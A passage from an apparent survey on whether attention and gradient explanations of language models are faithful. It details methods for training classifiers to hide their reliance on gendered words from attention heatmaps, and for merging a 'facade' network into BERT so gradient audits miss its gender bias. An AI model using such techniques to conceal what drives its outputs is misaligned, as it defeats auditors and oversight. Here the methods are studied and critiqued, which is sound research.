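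These shares measure sensitivity, so they don't show that nine-tenths of a word's information has been lost. In the same study, a linear map recovered the original token from the last layer's representation 93% of the time. A position can still be recognisable as "waste" even when most of what it passes on depends on the rest of the review.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace attention back through the layers to the input words. They average the heads in each layer and add the residual connection. If $W_l$ is the averaged attention matrix of layer $l$ and $I$ is the identity matrix, the adjusted matrix is

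$$A_l = 0.5\, W_l + 0.5\, I$$

*Attention rollout* multiplies these matrices, $A_L \cdots A_2 A_1$. This multiplies the weights along each path from an input word to a final position, then adds the results for all the paths. *Attention flow* treats the weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes, and computes the largest amount that could flow between the word and the final position. A path can carry only as much as its smallest weight allows.

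Suppose a model with two layers processes the review "awful film". The final position takes 0.4 from the middle position for "awful" and 0.6 from the middle position for "film". The middle position for "awful" takes 0.9 from the word "awful" and 0.1 from "film", and the middle position for "film" takes 0.3 from "awful" and 0.7 from "film".

| Word | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| awful | 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54 | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 |
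| film | 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.46 | 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 |

Rollout scores "awful" slightly higher, while flow gives the two words the same score. Abnar and Zuidema likewise found that flow tends to spread its scores over a group of words without separating them sharply.

They tested rollout and flow on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced tokens one at a time with an unknown-word token and recorded the effect on the model's output. The rank correlation with these effects was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. But raw attention in the first layer reached 0.69, so choosing a different layer gave most of the same gain. On DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned to classify sentiment, correlations with gradients were very low for all three: 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout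 and 0.14 for flow.

Neither method uses value vectors, so a sink counts at its full attention weight even if it contributes little. Abnar and Zuidema also warned that both methods favour early tokens in models that generate text from left to right, because every later position can attend to those tokens. *AtMan* (2023) reports a test of rollout on such a model, where the task was to find the passage that answers a question. Rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method, which changes attention scores and measures the effect. Flow was too slow to test on large models, since the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the text's length. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) makes a weaker claim for rollout, using it to describe propagation through attention rather than the exact evolution of the model's representations.

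### Flows as Shapley values

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, gave attention flow a theoretical defence. The Shapley value comes from game theory and divides a payoff among players who work together. Let $v(S)$ be the payoff that a group $S$ earns. The Shapley value of player $i$ is the average amount that $i$ adds, over all $n!$ orders in which the players could join:

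$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{R} \big[ v(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^R) \big]$$

where $P_i^R$ is the set of players who join before $i$ in order $R$. It is the only division that uses up the whole payoff, gives nothing to players who never add anything, treats equal contributors equally and adds up across games. It also handles redundancy better than leave-one-out. If either of two words is enough for a prediction, leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, while their Shapley values are equal and positive.

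Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proved that raw attention weights can't be Shapley values unless every player receives equal attention. In their setup, the payoff has to be the total attention given by the group. The weights of any token that attends to others sum to 1, so it adds 1 to that total, and its Shapley value is 1 however much attention it receives. For attention flows, they take the players from a single layer, compute the maximum flow once for the whole network, and define a group's payoff as the flow through its members. Each player then adds its own flow to the payoff regardless of the order in which players join the group, so its flow is its Shapley value.

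Bibal and colleagues saw this as a sign that attention might explain predictions if researchers used it differently, but the proof offers little support for that. Its Shapley values divide up the amount of flow, not the model's prediction. Because the flow is computed only once, each group's value in the game is just the sum of its members' scores. Any set of scores, including a fixed row of raw attention weights, gives the Shapley values of a game defined this way. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022), which extends the method to models that generate text, calls the correspondence trivial and adds that the original construction may not treat equal contributors equally.

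### Attention, gradients and LIME in one model

Lopardo and colleagues could avoid these approximations because their one-layer classifier is small enough to analyse directly. It has no residual connections, each of its $K$ heads uses only the query of an added classification token, and the model averages the heads' scores:

$$f = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \sum_{t} \alpha_t^{(i)}\, w^{(i)} \cdot v_t^{(i)}$$

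Here $w^{(i)}$ is the vector of output weights for head $i$. The contribution of token $t$ through one head is therefore $\alpha_t\, w \cdot v_t$ divided by the number of heads. Gradient times input contains this product as its first term.

Lopardo and colleagues then derived a formula for LIME's scores when an unknown-word token stands in for each removed word. For long texts in which no word repeats, the LIME score of token $t$ is approximately

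$$\beta_t \approx \frac{3}{2K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} w^{(i)} \cdot \big( \alpha_t^{(i)} v_t^{(i)} - \bar\alpha_t^{(i)} \bar v_t^{(i)} \big)$$

where the bars mark the attention weight and value vector of the unknown-word token at the same position. LIME therefore compares the word's contribution with that of its replacement, and a poor choice of replacement can hide a word that matters. The formula closely matched LIME's actual scores on a 99-token review, even though some words in it repeated.

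Lopardo and colleagues' main result is that LIME, like gradient times input, reflects the whole product $\alpha_t\, w \cdot v_t$, not just $\alpha_t$. If $w \cdot v_t = 0$, the token contributes nothing however much attention it receives. They conclude that gradients and LIME give more useful explanations than attention weights alone. In their model, though, an analyst could calculate $\alpha_t\, w \cdot v_t$ directly instead of using any of the three methods. In a deeper model, many further layers take the place of $w$, and they warn that errors in approximations like theirs could build up from one layer to the next.

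## Whether a model can be trained to hide what it uses from its attention weights

A developer can train a model to rely on words that barely appear in its attention heatmap. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained text classifiers to give almost no attention to words such as "she" and "Mr." while still using them to make predictions.

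They worried that a biased model could pass a check like that of De-Arteaga and colleagues, who had used attention on gendered words as evidence of gender bias in models that predict people's occupations. This could happen if a developer lowered the attention on those words without lowering the model's reliance on gender.

Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights of models that had already been trained, but Pruthi and colleagues trained models to produce misleading weights. Such a model computes the misleading weights itself for every text, so an auditor who extracts them in the normal way will find nothing odd. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained a complete model, but only to attend differently from another model, not to avoid particular words.

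### A penalty on attention to chosen words

The developer first lists the *impermissible tokens*, the words that the model is not supposed to rely on. Let $m_i$ be 1 if token $i$ is on the list and 0 otherwise. The sum $\alpha^\top m$ is then the *attention mass* on the impermissible tokens, meaning the total of their attention weights. Pruthi and colleagues add a penalty $\mathcal{R}$ to the ordinary training loss $\mathcal{L}$:

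$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} + \mathcal{R}, \qquad \mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log(1 - \alpha^\top m)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is 4.6 for an attention mass of 0.99, 0.69 for a mass of 0.5, and only 0.01 for a mass of 0.01. The penalty applies only to attention weights, and the ordinary loss still rewards correct predictions, so the model can lower its total loss by using the impermissible words while keeping their attention weights small.

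A transformer has many heads, and the developer has to decide which of them to control. One version of the penalty averages over the set of heads $H$, and the other applies only to the head with the largest attention mass on the impermissible tokens:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{mean}} = -\frac{\lambda}{|H|} \sum_{h \in H} \log(1 - \alpha_h^\top m), \qquad \mathcal{R}_{\max} = -\lambda \min_{h \in H} \log(1 - \alpha_h^\top m)$$

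The second version is designed for an auditor who inspects the heads one by one, which can give a very different result from averaging them. In the ordinary BERT model for occupations, heads put an average of 13.9% of their attention on gender words, but the highest share for a single head was 99.7%.

Pruthi and colleagues tried $\lambda$ values of 0.1 and 1. They saved the model after each pass through the training data and picked the version with the lowest attention mass among those within 2% of the original accuracy.

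### Four tasks that need the hidden words

To show that a model still uses the impermissible words, Pruthi and colleagues needed tasks on which a model does worse without them. They used four, each with two possible answers:

- **Occupation.** The model reads a short biography and decides whether the person is a surgeon or another kind of physician. More than 80% of the surgeons were men, and the researchers made gender a stronger clue by keeping only a tenth of the female surgeons and male physicians. Gender words make up 6.5% of the tokens. Pruthi and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 96.4% to 93.8% when they made these words neutral.
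- **Gender identification.** The researchers labelled Wikipedia biographies as male or female purely by their pronouns, and left out any with no gendered pronouns or with both kinds. A model that reads the pronouns can get every case right. Without them, the best model reached about 73%.
- **Sentiment.** Each film review comes with an unrelated opening sentence from Wikipedia. The whole review is impermissible, and without it a model can only guess.
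- **Reference letters.** The model predicts whether a graduate school admitted the applicant. The impermissible tokens are the percentile and rank that the referee gave, which make up only 1.6% of the text.

The strength of the evidence varies by task. If a model keeps 100% accuracy on gender identification, it must be using the pronouns in a large share of cases. On occupation the gap is only 2 to 3 percentage points, so by the same argument the model needs gender words for a few biographies in every hundred. It might use them in many more, but we can't tell from accuracy alone.

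### Results for the classifiers

Pruthi and colleagues tested a BiLSTM, BERT's base version, and a simpler model that applies attention directly to word embeddings, with no encoder. The table gives percentages for the stronger penalty, $\lambda = 1$. For BERT, it shows the attention mass of the head with the most attention on the impermissible tokens.

| Task | Model | Accuracy without the words | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with penalty | Ordinary attention mass | Attention mass with penalty |
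|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Embedding | 93.8 | 96.3 | 96.2 | 51.4 | 1.3 |
| Occupation | BiLSTM | 93.3 | 96.4 | 96.7 | 50.3 | < 0.01 |
| Occupation | BERT | 95.0 | 97.2 | 97.4 | 99.7 | < 0.001 |
| Gender | Embedding | 66.8 | 100 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 0.8 |
| Gender | BiLSTM | 63.3 | 100 | 100 | 96.8 | < 0.000001 |
| Gender | BERT | 72.8 | 100 | 99.8 | 99.7 | < 0.0001 |
| Sentiment | Embedding | 48.9 | 70.7 | 48.4 | 48.4 | 8.7 |
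| Sentiment | BiLSTM | 49.1 | 76.9 | 61.0 | 77.7 | 0.07 |
| Sentiment | BERT | 50.4 | 90.8 | 90.2 | 96.2 | < 0.001 |
| Letters | Embedding | 74.2 | 77.5 | 76.9 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Letters | BiLSTM | 74.7 | 77.5 | 74.2 | 4.9 | < 0.01 |
| Letters | BERT | 68.2 | 74.7 | 75.9 | 28.9 | < 0.01 |

On the occupation and gender tasks, all three models kept nearly all their accuracy while the attention mass on gender words fell to almost nothing. In the BERT occupation model, the most attention any head gave to gender words fell from 99.7% to less than 0.001%. A heatmap of these weights would suggest that the model ignores gender, and readers in a small human study in the same paper drew that conclusion.

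The two smaller models failed on sentiment. The embedding model's accuracy fell to chance, and the BiLSTM's fell by 16 points. Pruthi and colleagues call this the only outlier, but the BiLSTM's result on reference letters is also doubtful. With the stronger penalty, its accuracy was 74.2%, slightly lower than when the percentile and rank were removed, so there is no sign that it still used them.

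Pruthi and colleagues suspected that the smaller models had too few parameters to satisfy both parts of the loss on the sentiment task. Habacker, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Reproducing Learning to Deceive With Attention-Based Explanations*, tested this by doubling and quadrupling the size of the embeddings. The embedding model stayed at 51 to 52% under the stronger penalty, and the BiLSTM got worse, falling from 65% to 57%.

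Habacker and colleagues suggest instead that the task offers the model no other clues. The biographies contain clues besides the gender words, such as the name "Mark", while a random Wikipedia sentence contains no clue to the sentiment of a film review. This may explain part of the difference between the tasks, but it can't explain all of it, because BERT kept its accuracy on the same reviews. The other clues alone can't explain the results on gender either, because the models trained without gender words had the same clues and did worse.

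### Copying, reversing and translating

Pruthi and colleagues also tried to break the alignment that attention usually shows between an input and an output sequence. They built three artificial tasks on sequences of up to 32 tokens: copying the sequence, reversing it, and swapping the tokens in each neighbouring pair. In these tasks, each output token has one correct source token in the input, and they made that token impermissible. They did the same for translating image captions from English to German, using an automatic alignment tool to find the source words. All the models were recurrent. The table gives accuracy in percent for the artificial tasks and BLEU for translation, with the attention mass on the correct source in brackets.

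| Task | Ordinary attention | Penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | Uniform attention | No attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair swapping | 100 (94.5) | 99.9 (24.4) | 99.8 (0.03) | 97.8 (5.2) | 96.4 |
| Copying | 99.9 (98.8) | 100 (27.3) | 92.9 (0.02) | 93.8 (5.2) | 84.1 |
| Reversing | 100 (94.1) | 100 (27.6) | 99.8 (0.01) | 88.1 (4.7) | 84.1 |
| Translation | 24.4 (20.6) | 23.7 (7.0) | 20.6 (1.1) | 18.5 (5.9) | 14.9 |

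A model can reverse a sequence almost perfectly while placing 0.01% of its attention on the token it is about to write. The weaker result for copying is probably due to chance, since accuracy varied widely across the five runs and Habacker and colleagues got 99.9% with the same code.

Training a translation model to hide the alignment lowers its BLEU score. The stronger penalty lowered it by 3.8 points, and Habacker and colleagues found almost the same loss. The weaker penalty lowered it by less than a point, but how much of the alignment it hides is uncertain. Pruthi and colleagues report that the attention mass fell to 7.0%, close to what uniform attention gives, whereas in the repeated runs it fell only from 24.5% to 16.8%.

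Even the most heavily penalised translation model beat the models with uniform attention or no attention. Its misdirected attention was therefore still useful, though a reader couldn't use it to see which source word matched which translated word.

### How the information gets through

Pruthi and colleagues found two main routes by which impermissible words still influence the output.

One route is the recurrent encoder, which mixes information between neighbouring words. When the attention weights on the pronouns in the trained gender models were set to exactly zero, the BiLSTM still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly. The embedding model, which can't move information between positions, dropped to about 50%. In the artificial tasks, some models put their attention one or two positions away from the right token, and others put all of it on the first state. The pattern depended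 on the random starting values, so an auditor couldn't learn one pattern and correct for it.

The embedding model has to use the other route, which is to make the vectors longer. If "she" has a weight of 0.5 and a vector of length 2, its contribution to the weighted sum has length 1. Training can cut the weight to 0.005 and stretch the vector to length 200:

$$0.5 \times 2 = 0.005 \times 200 = 1$$

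The contribution is the same, though the heatmap shows a hundredth of the earlier attention. The other words now share 0.995 of the attention instead of 0.5, so their contributions roughly double unless their vectors also change. Pruthi and colleagues found that the pronouns' embedding vectors grew considerably during training in the embedding model, but not in the BiLSTM, where this growth was unnecessary.

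This may also be why the embedding model could hide its use of pronouns but not its use of opinion words in film reviews. Only a few pronouns need their embeddings lengthened, while reviewers can express an opinion with any of thousands of words. Pruthi and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Kobayashi and colleagues' measure, the length of the weighted vector, would expose this trick because that length is 1 in both cases. It wouldn't expose information that has moved to a neighbouring position, since the contribution does come from that position.

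BERT's case is less clear. Pruthi and colleagues restricted its self-attention so that permitted and impermissible words could not attend to each other. Only the classification token, whose final state the model uses for its prediction, could attend to both groups, and no other token could attend to it. This kept information about the impermissible words from reaching the classification token through the permitted ones. But Habacker and colleagues learned from the original researchers that the penalty covered only the last of BERT's twelve layers, so the classification token could still attend to the gender words in the first eleven, and the residual connections could carry that information forward.

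This is probably what happened. To make up for a weight that has shrunk 100,000 times, a vector would have to grow 100,000 times longer, which is hard in BERT because layer normalization keeps rescaling the representations. If so, the BERT result is less alarming than it looks, since the earlier layers may still have shown heavy attention to gender words. Neither paper reports the attention in those layers. A developer could extend the penalty to every layer, but it isn't known whether BERT would keep its accuracy with the restricted self-attention still in place.

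One could also argue that the manipulated weights are accurate. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) warn in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that when an explanation changes, the model's reasoning may have changed too. They make the point about small edits to the input text, but it also applies to retraining. The manipulated BiLSTM does ignore the states at the pronouns, as the test with zero weights confirms, and its attention weights reflect this correctly. The usual reading of the heatmap, that a low weight over "she" means the word didn't matter, is false.

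### Replication

Habacker and colleagues repeated the experiments with the original code and five sets of random starting values. They left out only the reference letters, which are private, and the human study. Their results agreed with the original on the main point. In the BERT model for the occupation task, the penalty reduced attention mass to 0.0008% in the head where it was largest, with accuracy still at 97%.

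The starting point was less stable: in their runs, the largest head of the ordinary occupation model gave gender words 65.5% of its attention on average, compared with 99.7% in the original. Their own version of the BERT classifier matched the original on occupation and gender, but on sentiment the stronger penalty lowered its accuracy from about 91% to 85 or 86%.

The manipulation takes little compute or tuning. Training BERT on the occupation task took about three hours on one graphics card, and the original researchers tuned no settings apart from $\lambda$. But the version of BERT in both papers has only about 109 million parameters, and no one appears to have published an attempt to apply the method to a large language model.

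### Is attention misleading only when somebody corrupts it?

A defender of attention can accept all of this and reply that it shows only that attention *can* be corrupted, because without the penalty, training doesn't push a model to keep its attention off the words it uses. The ordinary models in these experiments partly support this reply. On the two gender tasks, the embedding model and the BiLSTM gave gender words between 50% and 99% of their attention, although these words make up about 7% of the text. An auditor would have seen the problem in a heatmap of the attention weights.

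On the other tasks, ordinary attention was a poorer guide to what a model uses. Without any manipulation, the embedding model for sentiment put 48.4% of its attention on the review, which makes up 45.5% of the tokens. The rest, over half, went to a Wikipedia sentence unrelated to the film.

Ordinary training can also produce misleading weights by a different mechanism. Bibal and colleagues report that Bai and colleagues identified it in 2021 and called it combinatorial shortcuts. Suppose every document in a collection contains the same meaningless tokens A, B and C, which carry no information about the label because they are always there. The attention layer also receives information from the rest of the text, so it can select A in positive documents and B in negative ones, and the rest of the model can then infer the label from which token was selected. The heatmap highlights a meaningless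 token, and the words that determined the choice may get little weight.

The objection narrows the result but doesn't refute it. Pruthi and colleagues answer that even if ordinary attention weights are informative, readers can rely on them only if they know the model's training objective. The developer knows this objective, but a regulator or customer often doesn't.

Developers also adjust attention weights without intending to mislead anyone. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) lists several penalties on attention weights meant to reduce bias, including one that encourages the model to spread its attention widely so that it doesn't depend on a few words. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) reports that attention can be trained, to some extent, to look more like human reasoning without reducing accuracy.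 The resulting heatmaps still partly reflect what the developers wanted them to look like.

Gaci, Benatallah and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing Pretrained Text Encoders by Paying Attention to Paying Attention*, offer the best evidence that such a penalty can do what it is meant to. Their method, AttenD, trains BERT so that each word in a sentence attends equally to words for different groups, such as "he" and "she". They dispute the conclusion of Pruthi and colleagues, partly because they found that bias also fell in the model's predictions. (They also object that the critics of attention tested only recurrent models, which isn't true of Pruthi and colleagues.)

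To measure bias in predictions, they used pairs of sentences such as "The driver owns a van" and "The man owns a van". Neither sentence implies or contradicts the other, so an unbiased model should always answer "neutral". The table compares AttenD with three other methods on gender bias. Kaneko and Bollegala's method and Sent-D both adjust the model's representations, while counterfactual data augmentation balances the gendered words in the training text.

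| Model | Similarity of attention to gender groups (100 is best) | Correct "neutral" answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.5 | 36.5 |
| Sent-D | 86.5 | 45.1 |
| Kaneko and Bollegala's method | 82.7 | 53.3 |
| Counterfactual data augmentation | 82.5 | 65.4 |
| AttenD | 93.9 | 67.1 |

AttenD did best on both measures. But data augmentation improved the answers almost as much while making attention slightly less equal, so equal attention is not what makes a model's answers fair. AttenD made attention nearly equal, yet a third of the answers were still wrong.

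The two findings are compatible because the training objectives differ. Pruthi and colleagues trained their models on tasks where gender words improve accuracy, so training rewarded the models for using those words by another route. AttenD's training contains no such task and only equalises attention to the groups while keeping the rest of the attention close to that of the original BERT. A hiring model trained on biased past decisions would be more like Pruthi and colleagues' models, since gender would help it to predict those decisions.

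A penalty on attention can therefore guarantee something about predictions only if the developer also closes the other routes. *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (2026) tries to do this with an architecture that, unlike the BiLSTM and BERT, is meant to ensure that no biased dependency can bypass the attention matrix. It then penalises attention between sensitive features and the rest of the input.

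## Whether gradient explanations can be manipulated

A developer can give a model misleading gradients while barely changing its predictions, because a function can be tiny and steep at the same time. Take a model with one input, $f(x) = 2x$, whose gradient is 2 everywhere, and add

$$g(x) = 0.01 \sin(10{,}000x), \qquad g'(x) = 100 \cos(10{,}000x)$$

The added function never exceeds 0.01 in size, but its slope swings between −100 and 100. At $x = 1$, the output drops from 2 to 1.997, while the gradient drops from 2 to about −93. Someone who looked only at the gradient would conclude that raising $x$ lowers the output sharply. That is true if $x$ rises by 0.0001, but if $x$ rises by 0.1, the output goes up by about 0.2, nearly the same as without the added function.

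Integrated gradients barely notice the added function. Along the line from a baseline of 0 to $x = 1$, the slope of $g$ is negative about as often as it is positive, so the slopes cancel. With a single input, completeness makes the score equal to the change in output:

$$\mathrm{IG} = \big[f(1) + g(1)\big] - \big[f(0) + g(0)\big] = 1.997$$

This holds for the exact average, but software approximates it from a limited number of points. Averaging the gradient at the ten points 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1 gives about −10.6 instead of 1.997.

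With several inputs, even the exact average can mislead, because completeness fixes only the sum of the scores. Suppose the added function is $0.01 \sin(10{,}000(x_1 - x_2))$, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). The two inputs are equal all along the line, so the added function's slope is always 100 with respect to the first input and −100 with respect to the second. The integrated gradients scores therefore change by 100 and −100, although the output at (1, 1) hasn't changed. However, such a large change requires a coincidence like this one. At the input (1, 0.9), neither score changes by as much as 0.1.

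### Why training leaves gradients free

Training constrains a model's outputs on inputs like those in the data, and this often says little about the slopes. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, illustrate this with a bank whose loan model discriminates against women. The model's score is 0.9 times gender (1 for men, −1 for women) plus 0.1 times income. The bank adds a third input, the tax each applicant paid, which is always 0.4 times income. The quantity

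$$0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{tax}$$

is then zero for every applicant, so the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing a single decision. But the gradient changes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000), and gender now looks negligible beside income and tax.

Anders and colleagues also prove a general version. Suppose the data lie on a smooth $d$-dimensional surface in a $D$-dimensional space. Then for any model and any target heatmap, there is another model that gives the same outputs on all the data and has gradients that match the target with a mean squared error of at most $d/D$, once the values are suitably scaled. For images, $d$ is probably far smaller than $D$, so the match can be very close.

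Outputs constrain gradients even less when the input is text. A language model only receives embeddings from its vocabulary table, which are separate points, and the outputs at separate points don't determine the gradients there. In principle, two models could give the same output for every possible text and still have completely different gradients.

### The facade model

Wang and colleagues used this freedom to mislead gradient analyses of BERT. Their adversary, a developer facing outside inspectors, wants them to see harmless words highlighted. In preliminary runs, they trained the model itself to have misleading gradients, much as Pruthi and colleagues had trained misleading attention weights, but accuracy fell noticeably. They then trained a small separate network, the *facade model* $g$, and added its output to that of the target model:

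$$\tilde f(y \mid x) = f_{\text{orig}}(y \mid x) + g(y \mid x)$$

The facade gives nearly the same score to every class, so adding it rarely changes the predicted class. Its gradients are concentrated on tokens the developer has chosen, and if these gradients are large enough, they outweigh the target's.

To train the facade, let $a_j$ be the share of gradient times input, in absolute value, that falls on token $j$, and let $A$ be the set of positions to highlight. The loss is

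$$-\lambda_g \sum_{j \in A} a_j \;-\; \mathbb{H}\big(g(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term rewards the facade for concentrating its gradient on the chosen positions. The second rewards high entropy $\mathbb{H}$, which is greatest when the facade's predictions are uniform. Wang and colleagues set $\lambda_g$ to 1,000. They trained one facade to highlight the first word of the input and another to highlight stop words (common words such as "the" and "of").

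The two networks can run inside one transformer, with each layer computing both and their outputs added at the end. The target was BERT-base, and the merged model was the same size as BERT-large, so standard BERT-large code could run it. Wang and colleagues warn that the added network would be hard to detect by inspecting the model's parameters.

Merging hardly affected accuracy on most tasks. On the sentiment task, accuracy was 92.7% before merging, 92.8% with the first-word facade and 92.2% with the stop-word facade. The merged and original models gave the same prediction for 99% of the sentiment texts and 98% of the pairs in the inference task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy fell most in question answering, where the stop-word facade reduced the share of exactly correct answers from 77.0% to 73.4%.

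The table shows the percentage of validation texts in which the first word received the highest score. For the last column, Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the target model before merging, with a penalty that made its own gradients smaller.

| Task | Method | Original model | With facade | With facade and penalised target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Gradient | 8.3 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| Sentiment | SmoothGrad | 7.9 | 98.3 | 98.9 |
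| Sentiment | Integrated gradients | 2.2 | 2.8 | 47.8 |
| Inference | Gradient | 0.6 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| Inference | SmoothGrad | 1.1 | 97.1 | 98.2 |
| Inference | Integrated gradients | 0.3 | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| Question answering | Gradient | 0.5 | 49.0 | – |
| Question answering | SmoothGrad | 0.4 | 62.7 | – |
| Question answering | Integrated gradients | 5.6 | 5.6 | – |
| Occupation | Gradient | 5.8 | 97.4 | – |
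| Occupation | SmoothGrad | 6.4 | 87.9 | – |
| Occupation | Integrated gradients | 1.0 | 2.9 | – |

On three of the four tasks, the merged model's gradient heatmap almost always highlighted the first word, whatever that word was. SmoothGrad did little better, even though it averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

In question answering, the first word ranked highest in only about half of the cases, and its average share of the gradient score rose only from 1.0% to 11.4%. The facade itself had been trained successfully, since it ranked the first word highest in 99.7% of cases when run alone. Its gradient was probably too small to outweigh the target's, because the loss depends on where the facade's gradient falls, not on how large it is. The stop-word facade was also weaker on this task, raising the share of cases with a stop word on top from 12.1% to 40.8%, compared with a rise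 from 13.9% to 97.2% on sentiment.

### Why integrated gradients held up better

Wang and colleagues attribute the resistance of integrated gradients to implementation invariance, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines as giving identical scores to models that compute the same function. But plain gradients are also implementation invariant, because identical functions have identical slopes, and the facade manipulated them almost completely. Averaging the gradients along the path from the baseline to the text explains the resistance better. The outputs of a nearly uniform facade change little between the baseline and the text, so its integrated gradients must add up to a small total.

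This protection apparently arises because the facade's contribution to the merged model is too small to show beside the target's. When Wang and colleagues ran the sentiment facade alone, integrated gradients ranked the first word highest in every text. Penalising the target's gradients before merging reduced the target's advantage, and the first word then came top in 47.8% of the sentiment texts. On the inference task, the figure rose only to 5.6%, so an analyst can't know in advance how well integrated gradients will hold up on a given model.

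Counting only the top-scoring word can also hide a change. Wang and colleagues repeated the sentiment test with an LSTM in place of BERT. Under integrated gradients, merging reduced the share of texts in which the first word had the highest score from 6.1% to 3.8%, but raised that word's average share of the total score from 5.2% to 18.1%.

### Other analyses that rely on gradients

Some methods use gradients to decide which words to remove or replace. One of them, *input reduction*, repeatedly deletes the token with the lowest gradient score and stops before the prediction changes. Analysts treat the remaining tokens as the important ones. On sentiment analysis, the stop-word facade raised the share of stop words among the remaining tokens from 21.7% to 61.5%, and the share of reduced texts containing only stop words from 4.8% to 28.3%. The inference results were similar, but in question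 answering the share of stop words rose only from 24.2% to 28.1%.

These reduced texts correctly show that the merged model gives the same prediction for a few leftover stop words as for the whole review, but it is a mistake to infer that the model relied on those words when given the whole review.

*HotFlip* swaps the token that has the largest gradient for another token, also chosen using gradients, and repeats this until the prediction changes. With the original model, one replacement was enough for 31.7% of sentiment texts. With the first-word facade, 31.4% needed two, because HotFlip usually used its first replacement on the first word. The stop-word facade was more effective, since HotFlip tried to replace the stop words before any word that mattered to the prediction. HotFlip is also a way to attack a model's predictions, so a developer could mistake the merged model for a more robust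 one.

### Hiding gender bias

Wang and colleagues then tested whether a facade could hide a bias that an auditor would want to find. They trained BERT on the occupation task of Pruthi and colleagues, in which gender is a strong clue. They reused the stop-word facade from the sentiment task instead of training a new one. A developer could therefore add the same facade to different models.

The next table gives the average share of the score that a gender pronoun received, and compares it with the average for all tokens.

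| Method | Original model | With facade |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.017 (15% above average) | 0.006 (56% below) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.017 (17% above) | 0.007 (51% below) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.021 (43% above) | 0.023 (54% above) |

After the manipulation, an auditor who relied on gradients or SmoothGrad would conclude that pronouns mattered less than the average word. Integrated gradients still ranked them above average. Even before the manipulation, the plain gradient scored pronouns only 15% above average, a difference that is easy to overlook in a heatmap.

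### Is the merged model a fair test?

Ju and colleagues object that the facade works only on analysts who use gradients without looking at the model's structure. An analyst who knew about the added network could ignore it and compute the gradients of the original part. Ju and colleagues see no compelling reason to use explanation methods blindly, since researchers can inspect a deep network's calculations, however complicated.

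That objection is fair for a developer debugging their own model, but an auditor usually depends on the developer to explain how the model was built. The auditor may have all the parameters and still not know that some belong to a facade. The objection therefore limits the result to cases where the developer has something to hide, which are the cases Wang and colleagues had in mind.

A different objection applied to manipulated attention weights: retraining might have changed how the model reached its predictions. That objection has less force here, because the original network stays intact inside the merged model and the facade adds almost nothing to the choice between classes. The gradient still correctly measures how the merged model responds to a minute change in an embedding, but it is a poor guide to which words produced the prediction. Only the versions with a penalised target are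 open to the objection, because Wang and colleagues retrained the original network for those.

The facade can't mislead methods that use only a model's outputs. For example, a facade with nearly uniform outputs hardly affects leave-one-out scores. Wang and colleagues expect that each such method has its own weaknesses, but are unsure whether a single model could mislead all of them.

### Changing the input instead of the model

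Someone who can't alter the model may still be able to alter what it receives. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed how far this can go with images. They chose a target heatmap $h^t$, often one that belonged to a different picture, and searched for a slightly changed image $x'$ that minimises

$$\lVert h(x') - h^t \rVert^2 + \gamma \, \lVert f(x') - f(x) \rVert^2$$

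The first term pulls the heatmap $h(x')$ towards the target, and the second keeps the model's output close to its original value. In one example, a picture of a dog received the heatmap of a cat. The experiments covered six explanation methods, with 100 images for each. The predicted class never changed, the outputs typically moved by about 0.001, and the changes to the images were hardly visible.

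The attack also succeeded on integrated gradients, one of the six methods. Completeness gives little protection because an attacker can move the scores from one part of the image to another without changing their sum.

The title's "geometry" refers to the set of inputs that all give the same output. For a model with two inputs, these sets are curves, like the contour lines on a map, and the gradient always points at right angles to the curve. If a curve bends sharply, a short step along it can turn the gradient a long way while the output stays constant. Take a model whose output is the distance from the origin:

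$$f(x_1, x_2) = \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$$

At the point (0.01, 0) the gradient is (1, 0), so only the first input seems to matter. At (0, 0.01) the gradient is (0, 1), and only the second seems to matter. The two points are only 0.014 apart, and the output is 0.01 at both.

Dombrowski and colleagues proved a limit on this effect. For gradients scaled to length 1, the change between two points $p$ and $p_0$ with the same output satisfies

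$$\lVert h(p) - h(p_0) \rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}| \; d(p, p_0)$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature nearby and $d$ is the distance along the curve or surface. In the example, the curvature is 100 and the distance along the circle is 0.0157, so the limit is 1.57, and the gradient actually changes by 1.41. Many image classifiers are built from functions with sharp corners, where the curvature has no upper limit. Smoothing those corners makes heatmaps harder to manipulate, and SmoothGrad has a similar effect.

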